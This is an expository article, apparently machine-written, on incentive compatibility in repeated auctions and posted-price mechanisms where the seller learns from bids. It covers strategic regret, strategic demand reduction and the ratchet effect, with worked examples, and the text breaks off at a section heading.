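# Incentive compatibility in auctions that learn from bids

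## Auctions that learn from bids, and what truthfulness means in them

An auction is a rule that uses bids to decide who gets the item and what each bidder pays. Each bidder has a value, the most the item is worth to them, which only they know. Since the 1960s, economists have looked for rules under which bidders can do no better than bid their value. Such a rule is called incentive compatible. It makes bidding easy and gives the seller honest information about demand.

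Most of the classical theory concerns a single sale. Online advertising works differently. Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, describe platforms that run billions of auctions a day, store the bids, and use them to set the terms of later auctions. A rule that is truthful in each auction taken alone may then reward a bidder for misleading the seller's algorithm. ("Seller" here means whoever runs the auction and its algorithm, including an advertising exchange that sells space on behalf of newspapers.)

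### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, every bidder submits one bid in private, the highest bidder wins, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that truthful bidding is optimal under this rule. If a bidder values the item at v and the highest rival bid is m, the bidder's utility is v − m after a win and zero after a loss. A bid b above v changes the outcome only when v < m < b, and the bidder then wins but pays more than the item is worth to them. A bid b below v changes the outcome only when b < m < v, and the bidder then loses an item they could have bought at a profit. So bidding v is never worse than any other bid, whatever the rivals do, and the bidder doesn't need to know anything about them.

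The proof works because the winner's own bid does not set the price. In a first-price auction, where winners pay what they bid, a truthful bid earns zero. Bidders therefore bid below their value, which is called shading. With n bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], Nedelec and colleagues derive an equilibrium bid of (n − 1)/n times the value, so two bidders would each bid half their value. Advertising exchanges have increasingly adopted first-price rules in recent years, though most of the theory of learning sellers developed around the second-price auction.

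### Reserve prices and the lone bidder

A second-price auction can raise very little when one bidder bids far more than the rest. In 1990 the government of New Zealand sold radio spectrum licences this way, expected about NZ$250 million, and raised about NZ$36 million. One firm bid NZ$100,000 for a licence and paid less than NZ$40. A reserve price, the lowest price at which the seller will sell, guards against this. The highest bidder wins only by bidding at least the reserve r, and pays the larger of r and the second-highest bid. Vickrey's argument still holds because the reserve acts like one more rival bid, so the larger of m and r takes the place of m. A reserve can be common, applying to all bidders, or personal, applying to one.

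Reserves reduce total welfare (revenue plus the bidders' utility) because the seller sometimes keeps an item that a bidder wanted. Take two bidders with values uniform on [0,1] and a reserve of 1/2. With probability 1/4, both values fall below the reserve and the item goes unsold. With probability 1/2, exactly one value is above it and the seller receives 1/2. With probability 1/4, both are above it and the seller receives the lower value, which averages 2/3. Expected revenue is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12, compared with 1/3 without a reserve. Each bidder's expected utility halves from 1/6 to 1/12, and total welfare drops from 2/3 to 7/12.

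When there is only one bidder, there is no second bid, so the reserve alone sets the price. The auction becomes a posted price (a take-it-or-leave-it offer), and truthful bidding means accepting exactly when the price is no higher than the bidder's value. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) gives an example from advertising, in which a user opens a web page and only one advertiser is interested in that user.

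The best posted price is easy to compute for a seller who knows the distribution of values. Let F(r) be the probability that the value lies below r. The buyer accepts with probability 1 − F(r), so expected revenue is

r(1 − F(r)).

For values uniform on [0,1], revenue is r(1 − r). Its derivative, 1 − 2r, is zero at r = 1/2, where revenue is 1/4. A price of 0.3 brings in 0.21, and a price of 0.8 brings in 0.16. For a general distribution with density f, the best price solves r = (1 − F(r))/f(r), which is where the bidder's "virtual value", v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), crosses zero.

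Roger Myerson's 1981 work extends this to many bidders. Suppose their values are independent draws from one distribution whose virtual value increases with v (a "regular" distribution). Then the second-price auction with this same reserve earns at least as much as any other way of selling the item once. The reserve does not depend on the number of bidders. If values are uniform on [0, 1], it is 1/2 whether there is one bidder or ten. The revenue of this auction is Myerson's benchmark, and researchers judge learning sellers against it.

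Repeating an auction does not by itself give the seller a reason to change the reserve price. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014), in *Dynamic Reserve Prices for Repeated Auctions*, prove that when each bidder's value stays the same in every round, a seller who knows the distribution of values should keep the reserve constant. In a later paper with the same title, Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2020), bidders draw a new value each round, and a mechanism with up-front fees can exceed the constant-reserve benchmark, taking nearly all of the bidders' gains from trade.

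### Learning the distribution

Calculating the price of 1/2 required knowing F. A wine auctioneer can ask an expert what a bottle might fetch, but an exchange that sells billions of impressions (single showings of an ad to a user) has no such expert. It can use its records of bids instead. If bidders in a second-price auction are truthful, each recorded bid equals the bidder's value, so the records are a sample from F.

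Posted prices reveal less than bids. In the setting of *Regret Minimization for Piecewise Linear Rewards* (2025), the seller sees only whether the item sold. If it sells at 0.5, it would also have sold at 0.4, but the seller can't tell whether it would have sold at 0.6. To find out, the seller has to post 0.6 and risk losing the sale.

This is the trade-off at the centre of the "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payoffs. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines exploration as trying options to acquire information, and exploitation as making the best near-term choice on the information at hand. Regret measures how well an algorithm balances them. If the best option earns μ* per round on average, and the option chosen in round t earns μ(a_t), regret over T rounds is

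R(T) = μ*·T − [μ(a_1) + … + μ(a_T)].

In the uniform example, μ* is 1/4, so each round at a price of 0.8 adds 0.09 to the regret. An algorithm is no-regret if its regret per round tends to zero as T grows.

The simplest such algorithm explores first. With two options, it tries each N times, then plays the one with the better average in the remaining rounds. Exploration adds at most about N to the regret. After N tries, the averages are accurate to within roughly √(log T / N), so a wrong choice adds about that much regret in each later round. Total regret is therefore at most of order N + T·√(log T / N). The two terms balance when N is near T^(2/3), and regret is then of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

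Algorithms that keep adjusting do better. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* describes one for posted prices, which lays out a grid of about T^(1/4) prices and favours those with the highest optimistic estimates. Under some conditions on demand, its regret is of order √T, again up to logarithmic factors. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, this reduces regret from 10,000 to 1,000.

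### Where one-round truthfulness fails

All these guarantees assume that the buyer answers honestly. Suppose a lone bidder with value 0.8 is offered a price of 0.5 today, and the seller's algorithm will post 0.7 tomorrow after a sale and 0.3 after a refusal. Accepting earns 0.3 today and 0.1 tomorrow. Refusing earns nothing today and 0.5 tomorrow. Vickrey's argument still holds within each round, but it relies on the price being independent of the bidder's own bid, and the algorithm uses today's bid to set tomorrow's price. A forward-looking bidder, one who maximizes total utility over all rounds, considers both today's utility and the effect on tomorrow's price. If the bidder multiplies utility by a discount factor γ for each round of delay, refusing is better whenever 0.5γ > 0.3 + 0.1γ, or γ > 0.75.

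None of this arises if every bidder appears only once. Slivkins uses the example of a store that sells an app or a song, where each new customer sees a price, buys or does not, and never returns. The store still learns from each customer's decision, but this affects only the prices that later customers see. Each customer's own price comes from earlier customers' decisions, so the customer can't change it, and the one-round proof applies in full. The store still has the statistical problem of learning what price to set, and it loses the usual amount of revenue while trying different prices. The same is true in a market of very many small buyers, none of whom can move later prices.

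Nedelec and colleagues place eBay near this end, since a typical buyer there joins a few auctions at most. Advertising exchanges are at the other end. Most advertisers buy through demand-side platforms, firms that bid on their behalf, and a handful of these firms meet the same seller billions of times a day. The number of repeat encounters depends on who makes the bidding decisions, so a thousand advertisers who each want one impression but leave the bidding strategy to the same platform amount to one bidder who returns a thousand times.

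The effective horizon, T_γ = 1 + γ + γ² + … summed over all the rounds, measures how much a bidder values future rounds. It equals 1 for a bidder who ignores the future and approaches 10 for a bidder with γ = 0.9 as the number of rounds grows.

### Learning values and learning clicks

In the examples so far, the seller wants to learn the bidders' values, which the bidders already know. In search advertising, the seller often has to learn how likely users are to click on each ad. These advertisers typically pay per click, so an ad's value in the auction is the advertiser's value for a click times the click rate.

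*Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) isolates this problem. Each advertiser has a private value per click and submits one bid at the start. The seller then shows one ad per round for T rounds, sees whether the user clicks, and collects payments at the end. Neither the seller nor the advertisers know the click rates beforehand. Regret is lost welfare, not lost revenue, because payments pass from advertiser to seller and cancel out in welfare. If advertiser A values a click at 2 with a click rate of 0.1, and B values a click at 1 with a click rate of 0.3, each showing of A adds 0.1 to regret.

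Advertisers cannot fake clicks by changing their bids, but bids determine which ad the seller shows and therefore which click rate the seller learns. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025) describes how an advertiser could exploit this. A platform gives a newcomer a generous provisional score, which raises the price an established advertiser pays. The established advertiser can bid low for a while so that the newcomer wins. If the score was too generous, users' behaviour brings it down, and the established advertiser then faces weaker competition. The paper's main model rules this out by assuming that bidders care only about the current period, which makes truthful bidding optimal.

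### Senses of "incentive compatible"

Papers in this field use "truthful" and "incentive compatible" for properties of quite different strength. These properties differ in the period over which a bidder compares strategies, what the bidder assumes about the other bidders, and which random events the comparison averages over.

In a single round, a mechanism is incentive compatible in dominant strategies if, for every value and every set of rival bids, bidding the value gives a bidder at least as much utility as any other bid. The second-price auction meets this condition, with or without a reserve fixed in advance. Bayesian incentive compatibility requires only that truthful bidding be best on average over the rivals' values when the rivals are also truthful. First-price auctions generally satisfy neither condition.

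Kanoria and Nazerzadeh call a repeated mechanism incentive compatible if, judged before the first round, no plan for bidding across all rounds is better for a bidder than always bidding truthfully, provided the other bidders always do so.

**All rounds, judged at every point.** Dynamic incentive compatibility requires truthful bidding to be the best plan from every round onward, after every possible history, when the others are truthful. *Optimal Dynamic Auctions are Virtual Welfare Maximizers* (2018) defines it by working backwards. In the last round nothing lies ahead, so the one-round condition must hold. In any earlier round t, the bidder's total

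(utility in round t from bidding b) + γ·(expected utility from later rounds, given b)

must be greatest when b equals the true value, on the assumption that the bidder will be truthful from then on.

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) gives the version of incentive compatibility that most later work adopts, called "periodic ex post". It requires truth-telling to be a best response whatever the history and whatever the other bidders' current information. "Ex post" means that a bidder who learned the others' current values would still not want to change the bid. "Periodic" means that this holds only for information that has arrived by the present round, so a bidder may well regret the bid when later information arrives.

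The periodic ex post condition applies after "every possible history", which excludes some mechanisms that look truthful. The revelation principle is the theorem that lets a designer consider only mechanisms with truthful reports. *Fair Allocation in Dynamic Mechanism Design* (2024) points out that, in dynamic settings, this principle guarantees truthfulness only for bidders who have been truthful so far. A bidder who has lied once might then gain by continuing to lie. Under the periodic ex post condition, returning to truthful bidding is also optimal for that bidder.

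The repeated-game definitions assume truthful rivals because truthful bidding may not be a dominant strategy over all rounds, even in a plain second-price auction that learns nothing. Suppose a rival who can see past bids will bid 1 in every later round if someone bids above 0.5 in the first, and zero otherwise. A bidder with value 0.6 should then bid below 0.5 in the first round.

Whether an auction is truthful also depends on how the model adds up a bidder's utility across rounds. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh use the long-run average over infinitely many rounds, which a gain confined to the first thousand rounds does not change. But those rounds may account for nearly all the utility of a bidder who discounts the future, so a proof of truthfulness under one criterion does not automatically hold under the other.

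When the seller learns click rates, chance enters through users' clicks. A click realization is a table that records, for each ad and each round, whether the user would click if the seller showed that ad. Babaioff and colleagues call a mechanism truthful if, for every click realization and every set of rival bids, an advertiser does at least as well by bidding the true value per click as by bidding anything else.

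Truthfulness **in expectation over clicks** is the weaker condition. It requires only that truthful bidding be optimal on average, for each set of click rates. For example, a seller has one impression with a known click rate of 1/2 and sells it for a flat fee of 0.4 if the advertiser reports a value per click of at least 0.8. Truthful bidding is optimal on average, but an advertiser with value 1 who pays the fee and gets no click would have been better off reporting zero. If the seller charges 0.8 per click instead, the expected payment is the same, and truthful bidding is optimal whether or not the advertiser gets a click.

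Some mechanisms also make random choices. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2010), in *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, argue for treating this randomness separately from the randomness of clicks, because the seller controls the mechanism's choices, whereas the randomness of clicks depends on modelling assumptions that an advertiser may not share. In their "ex-post truthful" mechanisms, truthful bidding is therefore optimal for every table of clicks, on average over the mechanism's random choices. The stronger "universally truthful" property requires truthful bidding to be optimal for every outcome of those choices as well.

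**Approximate versions.** Exact truthfulness is often unattainable or too hard to verify, because finding a bidder's best plan means solving a large dynamic program. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh (2014) call a mechanism ε-incentive compatible if a truthful bidder, facing truthful rivals, loses at most ε per round of participation compared with the best possible plan. They call it (δ, ε)-dynamic incentive compatible if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the game unfolds so that no bidder, at any round, could gain more than ε per expected future round of participation by abandoning truthful bidding.

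How reassuring this is depends on the size of ε and on the bidder. In the two-bidder example with a reserve of 1/2, each bidder earns 1/12 per round, so an ε of 0.001 is about 1.2 percent of a bidder's profit. Over a million rounds that comes to 1,000 units, which may well be enough to pay an analyst to find a way to capture it. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins add that a small gain can justify a large departure from the truth, and that a bidder who expects others to deviate may have more reason to deviate too. They accept approximate guarantees where bidders would lie only for a significant gain.

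### Announcing the rule and keeping to it

Most of this work assumes that the seller announces the pricing algorithm before the first round and then sticks to it. In Kanoria and Nazerzadeh's model, the seller publishes a function that sets the next reserve price based on past bids. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions with strategic buyer* (2017) calls the assumption standard and says it matches practice in advertising exchanges.

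Bidders can plan against an announced algorithm. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013), in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, therefore evaluate a pricing algorithm by its regret against a buyer who responds to it optimally. This measure is now called strategic regret.

Committing not to use everything the bids reveal also helps the seller. Without this commitment, a bidder who once revealed a value of 0.8 could expect prices just under 0.8 from then on, and so would avoid revealing it. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh note that sellers who cannot commit earn less. Maximizing welfare instead of revenue does not require this commitment. Bergemann and Välimäki construct a mechanism that maximizes welfare by charging each participant the cost they impose on the others, and it needs no commitment beyond the current round's payments.

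Bidders in the 2020 model know the reserve function but do not see the current reserve price before they bid. Kanoria and Nazerzadeh observe that real exchanges may show bidders a lower reserve than the one they apply to the bidders' payments.

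## Rejecting acceptable prices to bring later prices down

A lone buyer facing a posted price can only accept or refuse it, so the buyer can be untruthful only by accepting a price above their value for the item or refusing one below it. Refusing a price below their value benefits the buyer when the seller responds by lowering later prices. Economists call this behavior strategic demand reduction. Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed developed a theory of it in *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, with advertising exchanges in mind.

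### A worked example

Suppose the buyer's value is 0.80 in each of 100 rounds. The seller announces an algorithm that posts a price of 0.25 for the first 10 rounds, 0.75 for the next 10, and whichever price earned more for the remaining 80.

A truthful buyer accepts every offer. Ten purchases at 0.25 give a utility of 0.55 each, and ninety at 0.75 give 0.05 each, for a total of 10. The seller earns 2.5 + 67.5 = 70.

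If the buyer wants the low price to win the test, the seller must earn less at 0.75 than the 2.50 it earned in ten rounds at 0.25. Four sales at 0.75 would earn 3.00, but three earn only 2.25, so the buyer can accept the first three offers at 0.75 and must refuse the last seven. The seller then posts 0.25 for 80 rounds. The buyer's utility is 5.50 + 0.15 + 44 = 49.65, and revenue drops to 2.50 + 2.25 + 20 = 24.75. By refusing seven offers, the buyer gives up only 0.35 in utility and saves 0.50 in each of the 80 later rounds.

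A buyer who discounts the future may prefer to be honest. With a discount factor γ per round, and counting from the first refusal, the lie pays if

0.05·(1 + γ + … + γ⁶) < 0.50·(γ⁷ + γ⁸ + … + γ⁸⁶).

The left side is the cost of the refusals and the right side is the saving. Multiplying both sides by 1 − γ and ignoring the tiny last term reduces the inequality to γ⁷ > 1/11, so γ must exceed about 0.71. A buyer with that discount factor has an effective horizon of only about 3.4 rounds, but can still gain from lying because each refused purchase was worth so little.

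More generally, suppose n refusals of a price p bring the price down to q for a long time. The lie pays when

γⁿ > (v − p)/(v − q).

A buyer with value 1 gives up 0.25 at each refusal, compared with 0.05 for the buyer with value 0.80, and in this example would lie only if γ exceeded about 0.85. The seller can also discourage lying by testing for longer. If each test lasted 100 rounds, the buyer with value 0.80 would have to refuse 67 offers, and would lie only if γ exceeded about 0.96. Amin and colleagues' Phased algorithm relies on this effect.

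### Why a faster learner is easier to deceive

If a buyer is truthful and their value never changes, the seller can find that value quickly by binary search. The seller posts 0.5, moves to 0.75 after a sale or 0.25 after a refusal, and keeps halving the range of possible values. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) observe in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that a single lie can bring the price below half the buyer's value.

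Take the buyer with value 0.80 again. Five refusals in a row convince the seller that the value is below 1/32, and no later price will exceed that. Over 100 rounds the seller earns less than 3, compared with nearly 80 from a truthful buyer. The liar's utility is at least 73. A seller who started at a price of 1 and cut it by 1 percent after each refusal would reach 1/32 only after 345 refusals. That seller learns slowly from an honest buyer too, which is the price of being hard to fool. (Amin and colleagues' Monotone algorithm makes this trade.)

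Standard bandit algorithms have the same weakness. If a buyer refuses every price above some small ε, those prices earn nothing, so any no-regret algorithm will eventually post prices of at most ε in nearly all rounds. Amin and colleagues point out that the smaller the algorithm's regret, the sooner this happens.

### Three kinds of regret

The seller in that last case has low regret despite earning very little, because ordinary regret compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned against the buyer's actual behaviour. If the buyer rejects every price above ε, the best fixed price is ε, which is the price the seller ends up posting.

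The two-price example shows how misleading this can be. Compare the truthful buyer with one who refuses every offer of 0.75, whatever has happened before:

| Buyer's behaviour | Revenue | Best fixed price against that behaviour | Ordinary regret | Shortfall from a truthful buyer at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 70 | 0.75, earning 75 | 5 | 5 |
| Refuses every 0.75 | 22.5 | 0.25, earning 25 | 2.5 | 52.5 |

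By ordinary regret, the seller does better against the buyer who is cheating.

Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed in 2012, allows for opponents who react to what the algorithm does. Its benchmark is the revenue a fixed price would have earned if the seller had posted it from the start and the buyer had followed the same strategy. This helps when the buyer's decisions depend on past prices. But the buyer in the second row refuses 0.75 whatever happened earlier, so the benchmark is still 25 and policy regret is still 2.5. For this reason, Amin and colleagues reject policy regret, as do Mohri and Muñoz Medina.

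Ordinary and policy regret both hold the buyer's strategy fixed when they ask what another price would have earned. But the buyer refuses 0.75 only because the algorithm rewards refusals. If the seller had announced a price of 0.75 for all 100 rounds, the same buyer would have accepted every time. Strategic regret takes this into account. Let p\* be the price that maximizes p·Pr(v ≥ p), and let a_t be 1 if the buyer accepts the price p_t in round t and 0 otherwise. For an algorithm A, a distribution of values D and T rounds,

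Regret(A, D, T) = T·p\*·Pr(v ≥ p\*) − E[a_1·p_1 + … + a_T·p_T],

where the buyer's decisions are the ones that maximize the buyer's own discounted utility against A. The first term is what a seller who knew D could earn by posting p\* in every round, since a buyer who cannot affect the price has no reason to lie. With a fixed value v and no restriction on prices, the first term is simply T·v.

In the example, the buyer who does not discount the future does best by refusing seven offers. With only two prices available, the benchmark is 75 and strategic regret is 75 − 24.75 = 50.25. An algorithm is no-regret in the strategic sense if its regret under the worst distribution D grows more slowly than T.

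### A lower bound that no algorithm can avoid

The seller in the example could choose a better algorithm, but Amin and colleagues prove that for every algorithm there is some buyer against whom strategic regret is at least T_γ/12, where T_γ is the buyer's effective horizon. The proof turns the repeated sale into a single sale.

Any pricing algorithm can be turned into a one-shot mechanism. The mechanism asks the buyer to report a value b, then simulates all T rounds between the algorithm and a buyer who has value b and plays optimally. It selects round t with probability γ^(t−1)/T_γ and applies that round's outcome to the real buyer. If the simulated buyer bought at 0.3 in that round, the real buyer gets the item for 0.3.

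A buyer with value v who reports b gets, on average, 1/T_γ times the discounted utility of following b's plan in the repeated game. By definition, v's own plan maximizes that utility, so truthful reporting is optimal and the one-shot mechanism is incentive compatible. The buyer also never expects to lose by taking part, because the repeated game always allows refusing every price.

The next step is to show that every such mechanism loses a fair amount of money for some value. Let x(v) be the probability that a buyer who reports v gets the item, and Rev(v) the expected payment. The loss at v is v − Rev(v). This is at least the buyer's utility, v·x(v) − Rev(v), which is at least what the buyer would get by reporting b, v·x(b) − Rev(b). Since a buyer with value b must not expect to lose, x(b) is at least Rev(b)/b. Putting these together,

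v − Rev(v) ≥ (v − b)·Rev(b)/b.

So if the seller collects a large share of a low value b, a buyer with a higher value v can act as if their value were b and keep substantial utility. Let b = 1/4 and v = 1/2. If the loss at 1/2 is at least 1/6, it already exceeds 1/12. Otherwise, by the inequality, Rev(1/4) is below 1/6, so the loss at 1/4 exceeds 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12.

Amin and colleagues state this lemma with 1/10, but their printed proof yields 1/12, the constant in their theorem. A different argument shows that 1/10 is also correct. If v is drawn so that Pr(v ≥ p) = 1/(e·p) for every p between 1/e and 1, where e ≈ 2.718, then every price in that range yields average revenue of exactly 1/e. With a single buyer, no one-shot mechanism earns more on average than the best posted price. The average value is 2/e, so the average loss is at least 1/e, or about 0.37, and the loss must be at least that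 large for some value of v.

The last step shows that the seller's strategic regret in the repeated sale is at least T_γ times the one-shot loss. The one-shot loss multiplied by T_γ is the sum of v − a_t·p_t over all rounds, with each round weighted by the buyer's discounting. Strategic regret is the same sum without the weights. If the buyer never pays more than v, no term is negative, so removing the weights cannot lower the total. A buyer may sometimes pay more than v to get lower prices later, but an optimal buyer never expects to lose overall from any round onward, since they could refuse every remaining price. Any overpayment is therefore followed by gains that justify it, and removing the weights makes those later gains count for more relative to the earlier loss, so the total still cannot fall.

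For a buyer who does not discount the future, T_γ equals T. The seller then loses at least T/12 against some buyer, which is a constant amount per round, so no algorithm can be no-regret. With γ fixed at 0.99, T_γ never exceeds 100 and this lower bound never exceeds 8.4, however many rounds there are.

A seller can still learn from a buyer who doesn't discount the future. Amin and colleagues describe a seller who posts a random price in every round, regardless of the buyer's past decisions. The buyer gains nothing by lying, so the seller soon has a good estimate of the distribution of values. The buyer has a reason to lie only when the seller uses that estimate to set prices.

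The bound comes from a buyer whose value never changes. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, point out that when the buyer draws a new value each round, the sum of many future values is nearly predictable, so a seller who can commit can charge for most of it. When the value is permanent, the seller doesn't know how much the future rounds are worth to the buyer, and the buyer has a lasting reason to hide that value.

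### Informed and patient buyers

Strategic regret assumes that the buyer knows the algorithm and calculates the best response to it. Real buyers may know much less, but refusing acceptable prices does not require much knowledge. In the two-price example, a buyer who refuses every offer of 0.75 gains 49.50, almost as much as the optimum of 49.65, without knowing how long the tests last or how the seller compares the prices. Finding out whether refusals work is also cheap for this buyer. If the seller never lowered the price, ten refusals at 0.75 would cost the buyer 0.50 in total, while a buyer with value 1 would lose five times as much.

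Amin and colleagues use advertising to make the case that buyers are impatient, arguing that sellers are far more willing to wait for revenue than advertisers are to wait for impressions. Someone who has just looked at a product online is worth much more to an advertiser than the same person will be later, and an impression for a film is almost worthless long after its release.

But γ applies to each round, and rounds on an exchange can be seconds apart. Suppose an advertiser takes part in 1,000 auctions a day and gives each day half the weight of the day before. This advertiser is very impatient by most standards, yet γ is about 0.9993 and the effective horizon is over 1,400 rounds, so they would certainly lie in the worked example. A seller who deals with them for several months can still hope for low regret relative to total revenue, because the number of rounds is then much larger than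 the effective horizon.

*Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) surveys models in which the seller knows the distribution of values and can commit to future prices. When the buyer and seller discount the future equally, a constant price is again best. A seller who is more patient than the buyer may gain by starting high and cutting the price over time, since impatient buyers with high values won't wait.

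### The ratchet effect

So far the seller has announced an algorithm and followed it. Without that commitment, the seller charges whatever looks best each day, so a buyer who reveals a high value faces high prices from then on. Economists call this the ratchet effect and also study it in regulation, where a firm that performs well may face a tougher target next time. Laffont and Tirole (1988) proved that, in their model of a regulated firm, no first-period incentive scheme leads every firm to reveal its ability.

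*Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014) illustrates the problem with a fishmonger who sells one fish a day to the same customer. In a two-day sale, the customer's value for a fish is drawn uniformly from [0,1] and is the same on both days. Neither side discounts. A fishmonger who could commit to prices in advance would charge 0.5 on both days and earn an expected 0.25 a day.

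This plan fails if the fishmonger cannot commit to it. If the customer refuses 0.5 on the first day, the fishmonger concludes that the value is below 0.5 and charges 0.25 on the second. A customer with value 0.6 would gain 0.2 by buying twice at 0.5, but 0.35 by waiting to buy once at 0.25. Only customers with values of at least 0.75 would buy on the first day. The fishmonger will anticipate this and can no longer infer from a refusal that the value is below 0.5.

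In equilibrium, each side's plan is the best response to the other's after every history, and the seller updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Suppose customers buy on the first day if their value is at least t, for some t of at least 0.5. After a refusal, the fishmonger believes the value is uniform on [0, t] and charges t/2. After a sale, the fishmonger charges t. A customer with value exactly t gets nothing on the second day after buying on the first, and gets t − t/2 by waiting. For this customer to be indifferent, the first-day price must be t/2 as well. Revenue over the two days is then

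(t/2)·(1 − t/2) + t·(1 − t),

which is greatest at t = 0.6. The fishmonger charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 after a sale or 0.3 after a refusal. Revenue is 0.21 + 0.24 = 0.45, which is 10 percent less than the 0.50 available with commitment. Knowing more about the customer makes the fishmonger worse off, because the customer knows how the fishmonger will use the information.

Fudenberg and Villas-Boas solve the same model for any common discount factor δ. The share of customers who buy in both periods is 2/(4 + δ), which falls from 1/2 when nobody cares about the future to 2/5 when δ is 1.

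Devanur and colleagues show that no seller can use this flexibility to earn more per day than the best one-day mechanism, generalizing a 1984 result by Baron and Besanko. If some equilibrium without commitment did earn more, a seller with only one item could ask for the customer's value, simulate that equilibrium, and carry out the result of a randomly chosen day. The customer would have no reason to lie, and the seller would earn more than the one-day maximum, which is impossible. Amin and colleagues use the same device for their lower bound.

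### Many rounds without commitment

The loss can grow from 10 percent over two days to nearly everything over many rounds. Hart and Tirole (1987), in *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, study a long relationship in which the buyer has one of two possible values, and in 1993 Schmidt extended the analysis to any finite number of values. According to Devanur and colleagues' summary of these results, the seller sets the price at the buyer's lowest possible value in all but the last few rounds. For values uniform on [0,1], total revenue stays below a fixed amount however many rounds there are, whereas a seller who can commit to future prices earns n/4 over n rounds.

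Suppose the buyer's value is either 1 or 0.4, and the seller posts a price p above 0.4 so that only a buyer with value 1 will accept. Accepting reveals the value, so the seller charges 1 from then on and the buyer's total utility is 1 − p, which is less than 0.6. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that the value is 0.4 and charges 0.4 from then on, so a buyer with value 1 gains 0.6 in every later round. Without discounting, refusing is better even if only one more round remains. With a discount factor δ and a long horizon, refusing is worth 0.6·(δ + δ² + …), which reaches 0.6 when δ is 1/2. The seller's attempt to separate the two values can therefore fail even when the buyer is not very patient.

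The ratchet effect depends on the seller recognizing the buyer. Liang's *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, a set of lecture notes on Hart and Tirole's paper, compares the seller's profit in several cases. If buyers are anonymous, a seller of a non-durable good earns the full commitment profit even without being able to commit, because a buyer who refuses today's price cannot lower the price they face tomorrow. If the seller recognizes buyers, profit is lowest with no commitment. A long-term contract that the two sides can renegotiate gives a profit between that and the full commitment profit.

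Other limited promises can help. Devanur and colleagues consider a seller who promises never to raise the price after a purchase but may lower it after a refusal, much as some telephone contracts guarantee a rate. A buyer who accepts a price keeps it for all remaining rounds, so revealing a high value is less risky. For uniformly distributed values, revenue over n rounds grows roughly as √(n/2). Over 100 rounds that is about 7, compared with 25 under full commitment. A promise never to lower the price would be harder to keep, because after a refusal both sides would benefit from breaking it.

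Sellers who expect strategic refusals may stop experimenting. In Loginova and Taylor (2006), *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, the buyer's value in each of two periods is 1 with probability λ and some lower amount ν otherwise. Only the buyer knows λ. Suppose λ is uniform on [0,1], ν is 0.5, and the seller tries a first price of 0.6. A buyer whose current value is 1 gains 0.4 by accepting but will then face a price of 1. Refusing lowers the next price to 0.5, which gives the buyer an expected gain of 0.5λ. So buyers with λ above 0.8 refuse, even though they are the most likely to have a high value next time. A sale is therefore weaker evidence of high demand than it would be with honest buyers, and the seller loses some sales to get it. Loginova and Taylor find that the seller often does best to post a price that reveals nothing.

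This result depends on what the seller can infer from a purchase. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) gives examples with two goods in which the ratchet effect need not appear, because the goods are substitutes or because buyers who place a high value on one tend to place a low value on the other. Buying the first good then doesn't signal that the buyer will pay a lot for the second, and the seller can profit from adjusting prices even without full commitment.

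### A mixture of naive and strategic buyers

In practice, a seller may face both small businesses that consider only the current price and large firms with specialized bidding software. Patel and colleagues add naive buyers, who accept any price up to their value, to the two-day model with uniform values. The seller cannot tell whether a buyer is naive and cannot commit to future prices.

If all buyers are naive, adjusting prices earns the seller 4/7, or about 0.571, compared with 0.50 from a fixed price. The seller charges 4/7 on the first day, then 4/7 again after a sale or 2/7 after a refusal. By Patel and colleagues' formula, revenue falls as the share of strategic buyers rises, dropping below 0.50 at about 37 percent and reaching its lowest point, about 0.436, at around 63 percent. It then recovers slightly to 0.45 when all buyers are strategic.

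Replacing a few strategic buyers with naive ones can reduce revenue, even though each naive buyer is more profitable on average. When everyone is strategic, the seller knows that many refusals come from buyers with fairly high values who are holding out. If some buyers are naive, a refusal is more believable because it might be honest, so strategic buyers hold out more often. Patel and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of value distributions, revenue rises with the share of strategic buyers when that share is near 100 percent.

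Over an infinite horizon, naive buyers have the opposite effect. With only strategic buyers, a discount factor of at least 1/2 and values that can be as low as zero, there is an equilibrium in which the seller gives the item away every day. Adding any naive buyers rules out that equilibrium, because they would pay a positive price. Patel and colleagues find other equilibria in which the seller does learn. They prove that in every equilibrium with two fairly mild properties, the seller earns at least a constant fraction of the commitment revenue, regardless of how many buyers are naive, as long as the discount factor is bounded away from 1.

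These better equilibria also exist when every buyer is strategic, though they fail the tests that earlier researchers used to single out the zero-price equilibrium. Losing nearly all revenue over long horizons is therefore only one possible outcome of rational play. The outcome to expect depends on how the seller interprets a refusal that should not occur in equilibrium, and Bayes' rule does not determine that interpretation.

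## Pricing rules that make early rejections costly

Despite the lower bound of T_γ/12 on strategic regret, a seller who is much more patient than the buyer can still keep regret low by raising the immediate cost of a false refusal, or delaying its reward, until most lies are unprofitable. These algorithms are not incentive compatible, since the buyer still lies in some rounds. Their designers prove only that the seller loses little revenue. Most of these proofs assume a buyer with a fixed value v and a discount factor γ below 1 who knows the algorithm and responds to it optimally.

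### Cutting the price slowly

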